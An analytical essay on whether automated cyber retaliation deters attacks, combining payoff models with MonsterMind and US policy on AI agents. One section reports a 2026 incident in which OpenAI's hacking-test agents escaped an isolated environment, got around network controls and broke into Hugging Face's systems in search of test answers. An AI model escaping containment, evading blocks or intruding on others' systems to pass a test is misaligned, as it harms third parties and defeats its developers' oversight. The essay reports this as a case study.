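Victims ignore many small attacks because responding to each one would hurt them more than it would help. Suppose an attack lowers the victim's payoff by 0.5, in the units of the earlier game, and tracing and punishing the attacker lowers it by another 2. Once the attack is over, the victim does better by ignoring it, and attackers learn to expect this.

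A machine that retaliated against every attack would remove this expectation. With 100 attacks a year and no retaliation, the victim loses 50. If certain punishment deters 90 of the attacks, the other ten cost the victim 2.5 each, including the retaliation, for a total of 25. Each retaliation loses money on its own, but the policy halves the yearly loss. The policy reduces the victim's losses as long as it deters more than 80 attacks in 100.

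Frequent attacks would also make the threat easier to prove, because attackers could see the machine retaliate and its owner would not have to persuade them that it existed or was switched on. Myerson notes that a state may use force against a minor provocation because its leaders hope the demonstration will deter other attacks, and each retaliation by this machine would be such a demonstration. Engineers could also count its mistakes and correct them, which they cannot do for a device that will fire at most once.

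Advocates of automation also point to the speed of attacks. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites an industry tracker showing that the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The article argues that defenders cannot keep up if a person has to approve every action, and that this approval is easier to give up in cyber operations than in air strikes because fewer lives are directly at risk.

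Speed is a good reason to automate defence, since a late defence may be useless. But punishment can deter even when it is delayed, as the prospect of prison can deter a thief even if the arrest would come a month later. The case for automating punishment therefore has to be that it makes punishment more certain.

### How cheap attacks differ from nuclear ones

| | Nuclear attack | Cheap attack |
|---|---|---|
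| Possible attackers | Nine states | Many states, gangs and individuals |
| Frequency | None since 1945 | Constant |
| Evidence of who did it | Often a missile's path | Often a trail through other people's computers |
| Harm from one attack | Up to the loss of a country | Usually small |
| What the attacker can lose | Its own country | Sometimes nothing within the victim's reach |

The number of attackers matters most when the threatened response is severe, because one attacker who ignores the threat is enough to trigger it. Making punishment more certain will not deter attackers who have little to lose, such as a gang that rents servers under a false name and lives under a government that protects it. Nor will it deter those who want the retaliation, such as a group that hopes to start a war.

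### Threatening a catastrophe

Suppose a country connects a machine to its nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in response to cyberattacks. Without the machine, the country has a 90 per cent chance each year of suffering an attack and losing 0.5, a hundredth of what it would lose in an unanswered nuclear attack. If the machine retaliates, the country loses 80, as before.

Under the earlier break-even condition, aH must be greater than qD + bR. Here aH is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Even if the machine never fires by mistake, b, the share of years with an attack that sets it off, must stay below 0.45/80, or about 0.56 per cent. For the country to gain from having the machine, the threat would have to cut the years with an attack from nine in ten to fewer than one in 177.

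Deterring every attack is very hard when there are many possible attackers. Suppose a thousand groups could attack, and the threat of automated retaliation is so effective that each has only a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one attacks that year is still about 1 per cent, so the country would be better off without the automated system.

The earlier threshold implies that a chance of retaliation of about 0.5 per cent is enough to deter an attacker who stands to gain 0.5 and lose 100, so the country could program the machine to fire with a probability of 1 in 200 after each attack. The country would be better off if this reduced the yearly chance of attack from 90 per cent to below about 50 per cent. But if the attacker cares only about the average result, a certain penalty of slightly more than 0.5 would deter it just as well, without the risk of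 destroying a city over a stolen database.

### Small replies and wrong targets

A machine could instead give small, graded responses, such as disabling the attacker's servers or deleting stolen files. Myerson suggests that a finely graded range of responses may make it harder for an enemy to exploit gaps in the definition of a provocation.

However, a small penalty deters only if it is likely to reach the attacker. An attacker who would gain g and suffer a penalty F with probability p will hold back when p × F is greater than g. Even if the machine always retaliates, p cannot be higher than the chance of identifying the attacker correctly.

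The table below is for a hypothetical victim that detects 90 per cent of attacks. It identifies the attacker correctly half the time if it does so immediately, and 90 per cent of the time after a month of investigation. When it is wrong, it always blames an innocent party.

| Who replies | Chance of replying to an attack the victim notices | Chance of punishing the attacker | Chance of punishing someone innocent |
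|---|---|---|---|
| A machine, at once | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Officials who usually let it pass, after a month | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| Officials who reply half the time, after a month | 50% | 41% | 5% |
| Officials whom a rule obliges to reply, after a month | 100% | 81% | 9% |

The machine deters far better than officials who usually do nothing. But officials who reply to half of the attacks they notice do almost as well and punish a tenth as many innocent people. A machine could wait until it was more confident, but would then lose its speed advantage.

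Keeping replies small limits the harm they do to innocent people, but it also limits what the attacker expects to lose. If proportionality caps the penalty at the victim's loss of 0.5, a 45 per cent chance of retaliation gives the attacker an expected loss of about 0.23. An attacker who gains more than that will carry on. The penalty may be smaller still in practice, because an attacker who uses hijacked computers loses almost nothing when the automated system disables them.

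Some attackers would even benefit from the machine, because they could use it to hurt a rival. Suppose an attacker gains 1 from an attack and has a 45 per cent chance of suffering a penalty of 10. Its expected result is −3.5, so it holds back. Now suppose that it values damage to its rival at 10 and can arrange for any wrong identification to point to that rival. If the chance of a wrong identification is also 45 per cent, the expected result rises to +1, and the attack becomes worthwhile.

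### Ten mistakes a year

A machine that handles 10,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly retaliates in one of every 1,000 cases will make ten such errors a year. To reduce that to one error in ten years, engineers would have to cut the error rate to one in 100,000.

Most of the ten mistakes might lead only to apologies and compensation. But if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a serious conflict, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent. Over 50 years, the risk would be about 39 per cent, the same as for the nuclear machine in the earlier example.

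A country that suffers wrongful retaliation may feel obliged to retaliate in turn. Myerson points out that states sometimes act against an opponent without expecting any direct gain, to keep their own threats credible.

A correctly aimed reply can also do more harm than its owner expects. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. Escalation is accidental when a malfunction, an error or a loss of control produces an act that the state never intended. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a line that the state did not know about. An automated system that disabled a server could cause inadvertent escalation if the server also supported the other country's air defences.

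### MonsterMind

The best-known example of automatic cyber retaliation is MonsterMind, a reported programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked thousands of its documents, described it in an interview published by *Wired* in August 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* summarises his account that MonsterMind would constantly search internet traffic for patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack, and could retaliate without human involvement.

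Snowden worried that the machine would hit the wrong country, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Somebody in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected that the NSA would need access to virtually all private communications entering the United States. Even that access might not have identified the attackers. In 2010 a congressional subcommittee concluded that tracing every online interaction was impractical and probably unconstitutional.

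The public evidence for MonsterMind is thin. The NSA declined to comment on the details, and the *Wired* article described the programme as "in the works". SecurityWeek reported that a leaked document showed the NSA developing a tool to detect attacks and respond automatically, while The Christian Science Monitor attributed the account to interviews with Snowden. Neither report establishes that the NSA finished the programme or used it. The claim that MonsterMind would also have struck back most needs confirming, because detecting and blocking attacks automatically would be unremarkable.

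The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) repeats another of Snowden's stories, about an NSA operation in Syria in 2012. Hackers trying to tap a major router disabled it by mistake and cut off much of the country's internet. One analyst said that if anyone caught them, they could blame Israel. The story rests on Snowden's word, and The Register doubted that one router could matter so much. If it is true, trained people with a carefully chosen target did far more damage than they intended, and they knew someone else might easily get the blame.

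### What American policy now allows

American policy has moved towards automation in cyberspace, but no public document clearly adopts automatic counter-attack. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its rules would not apply to a system like MonsterMind. Just Security described an update to the directive as pending and urged the department to tighten its definitions.

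The White House published a new cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the strategy prioritizes using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to "autonomously detect and disrupt foreign threats". "Disrupt" could mean blocking intruders from US networks or attacking their servers abroad.

The strategy also promises private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). *The Economist* read this as telling companies to "hack back". In IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026), a former Army lawyer replies that a strategy document cannot change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The lawyer adds that Microsoft drew criticism in 2013 for harming innocent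 third parties when it took down Citadel, a network of hijacked computers.

The Army is more cautious in practice. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the command is training AI agents to secure, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all of the agents' work still had a human in the loop. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analyst six months, so there is an obvious temptation to loosen these controls.

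In a separate effort called Project Griffin, the Army wants agents that respond automatically to threats on its networks. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that officials are still deciding which actions to allow, starting with the Army's own part of the network. The Army says its existing monitoring software detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure how often the software flags harmless activity, which matters more for a machine that retaliates.

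The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, also wants AI to make some defensive decisions without waiting for a person. But its head of cyber programmes, Brian Hermann, said the department was not ready to allow this at scale, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine Defense Work*. He was particularly worried that an enemy might corrupt the AI and control its responses.

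### Whom would a reply have hit?

The AI system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could hack and had removed some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI says in its technical report that its agents escaped from an isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

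Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on the company's systems, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents had been involved.

The two companies made the connection by comparing notes. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. This was nine days after the first breach. A machine that replied at once would have had to choose among these apparent sources:

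| Where the attack seemed to come from | Who owned it |
|---|---|
| A program on the cloud service Modal, which the agents used as a launch point | A customer of Modal |
| Accounts that the agents entered with exposed credentials | Ordinary users of Hugging Face |
| A public dataset through which the agents sent commands | A Hugging Face user, on Hugging Face's own platform |
| A storage account that held the agents' tools and stolen data | A user of another company |

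An immediate reply would probably have hit one of these bystanders or Hugging Face itself. It might also have destroyed evidence by wiping the launch point. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of recovering some of the agents' logs from there. Investigators used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

A more sophisticated system might have detected the name of OpenAI's server and directed its response at the right company, but an attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI would have left the same clue.

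Schneier says that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis. An American machine that retaliated within minutes could have started an exchange of attacks before anyone in China knew what the model had done.

### Can a threat deter an attack that nobody ordered?

OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended, and Hugging Face, the victim, agrees. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) quotes another employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

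A threat could have influenced the agents only if they had known about it and the punishment would have interfered with their task. An agent trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to care whether somebody later attacks its developer's servers. It might avoid an action that would lock it out of files it wanted, but that would be closer to denial than to punishment. Obstacles did not reliably stop these agents either. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from connecting to the internet, the agent found a way around the controls.

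People at OpenAI did make decisions that a threat might have changed. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, and it resumed the tests two days later. If OpenAI had expected severe penalties for any damage its agents did, it might have waited longer before resuming.

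A penalty of this kind would deter carelessness, and courts or regulators could impose it after an investigation. Schneier asks why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. Prosecutors might struggle to prove intent in OpenAI's case, but making companies liable for their agents would solve that problem much better than automatic retaliation would.

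### Automatic defence

Hugging Face's remedies included closing the security holes, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing stolen credentials and tightening access. These changed only its own systems, so they worked without anyone knowing who the attacker was.

Some of this work would benefit greatly from automation. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. Software that isolated the first machine as soon as it behaved strangely might have contained the attack. If the software had isolated the machine by mistake, Hugging Face would have lost some work and reconnected it.

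Automatic defences also make mistakes. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company lost some time switching to a model it could run on its own computers. An automated retaliation system that made the same error would have attacked the victim.

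An enemy can also exploit automatic defence by faking an attack so that the target disconnects itself. Disconnecting could harm a hospital as much as a real attack, so the least harmful response depends on what the system is used for. Isolating one computer or suspending one account may be enough, while the rest of the network keeps running.

Good defences can also deter. Suppose an attack costs 0.1 to mount and brings in 1 if it succeeds. It is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Defences that cut the chance from 16 to 8 per cent remove the reason to attack, even for attackers whom nobody could identify. But if AI reduces the cost to 0.01, an attack is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 1 per cent. The same defences would no longer deter attackers, although they would still stop 92 per cent of attempts.

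Defenders can try to raise attackers' costs again without touching any computer outside their own network. The Vanguard USA describes an Army plan to lure hostile AI agents towards decoys so that they "spend down their tokens", the units of text that AI companies charge for.

### Where automatic punishment might work

Automatic punishment is easiest to justify when the defender only withdraws something it provides. A company can suspend an account used to attack its systems, and a state can cut off a contractor's access to its network. The defender knows which account to act on and can restore access after a mistake, and the penalty deters users who value their access. The account's owner may still be innocent, as the Hugging Face users with exposed credentials were.

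Punishment outside the defender's own systems can deter only attackers who weigh consequences, have something to lose that the defender can reach, and leave enough evidence to be reliably identified. A foreign intelligence agency or an established company may meet all three conditions. Anonymous gangs, people who want to provoke a war, and AI agents acting without orders mostly do not.

Even against an identifiable attacker, officials bound by a rule to respond after a month's investigation get the best results in the earlier table. They punish the attacker 81 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the machine, because the rule removes the temptation to let the attack pass and leaves time to find out who did it. A legislature could create such a rule by requiring set sanctions once investigators have named the culprit, unless the president publicly waives them. Attackers might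 still hope for a waiver, especially if their government was negotiating a trade deal with the president.
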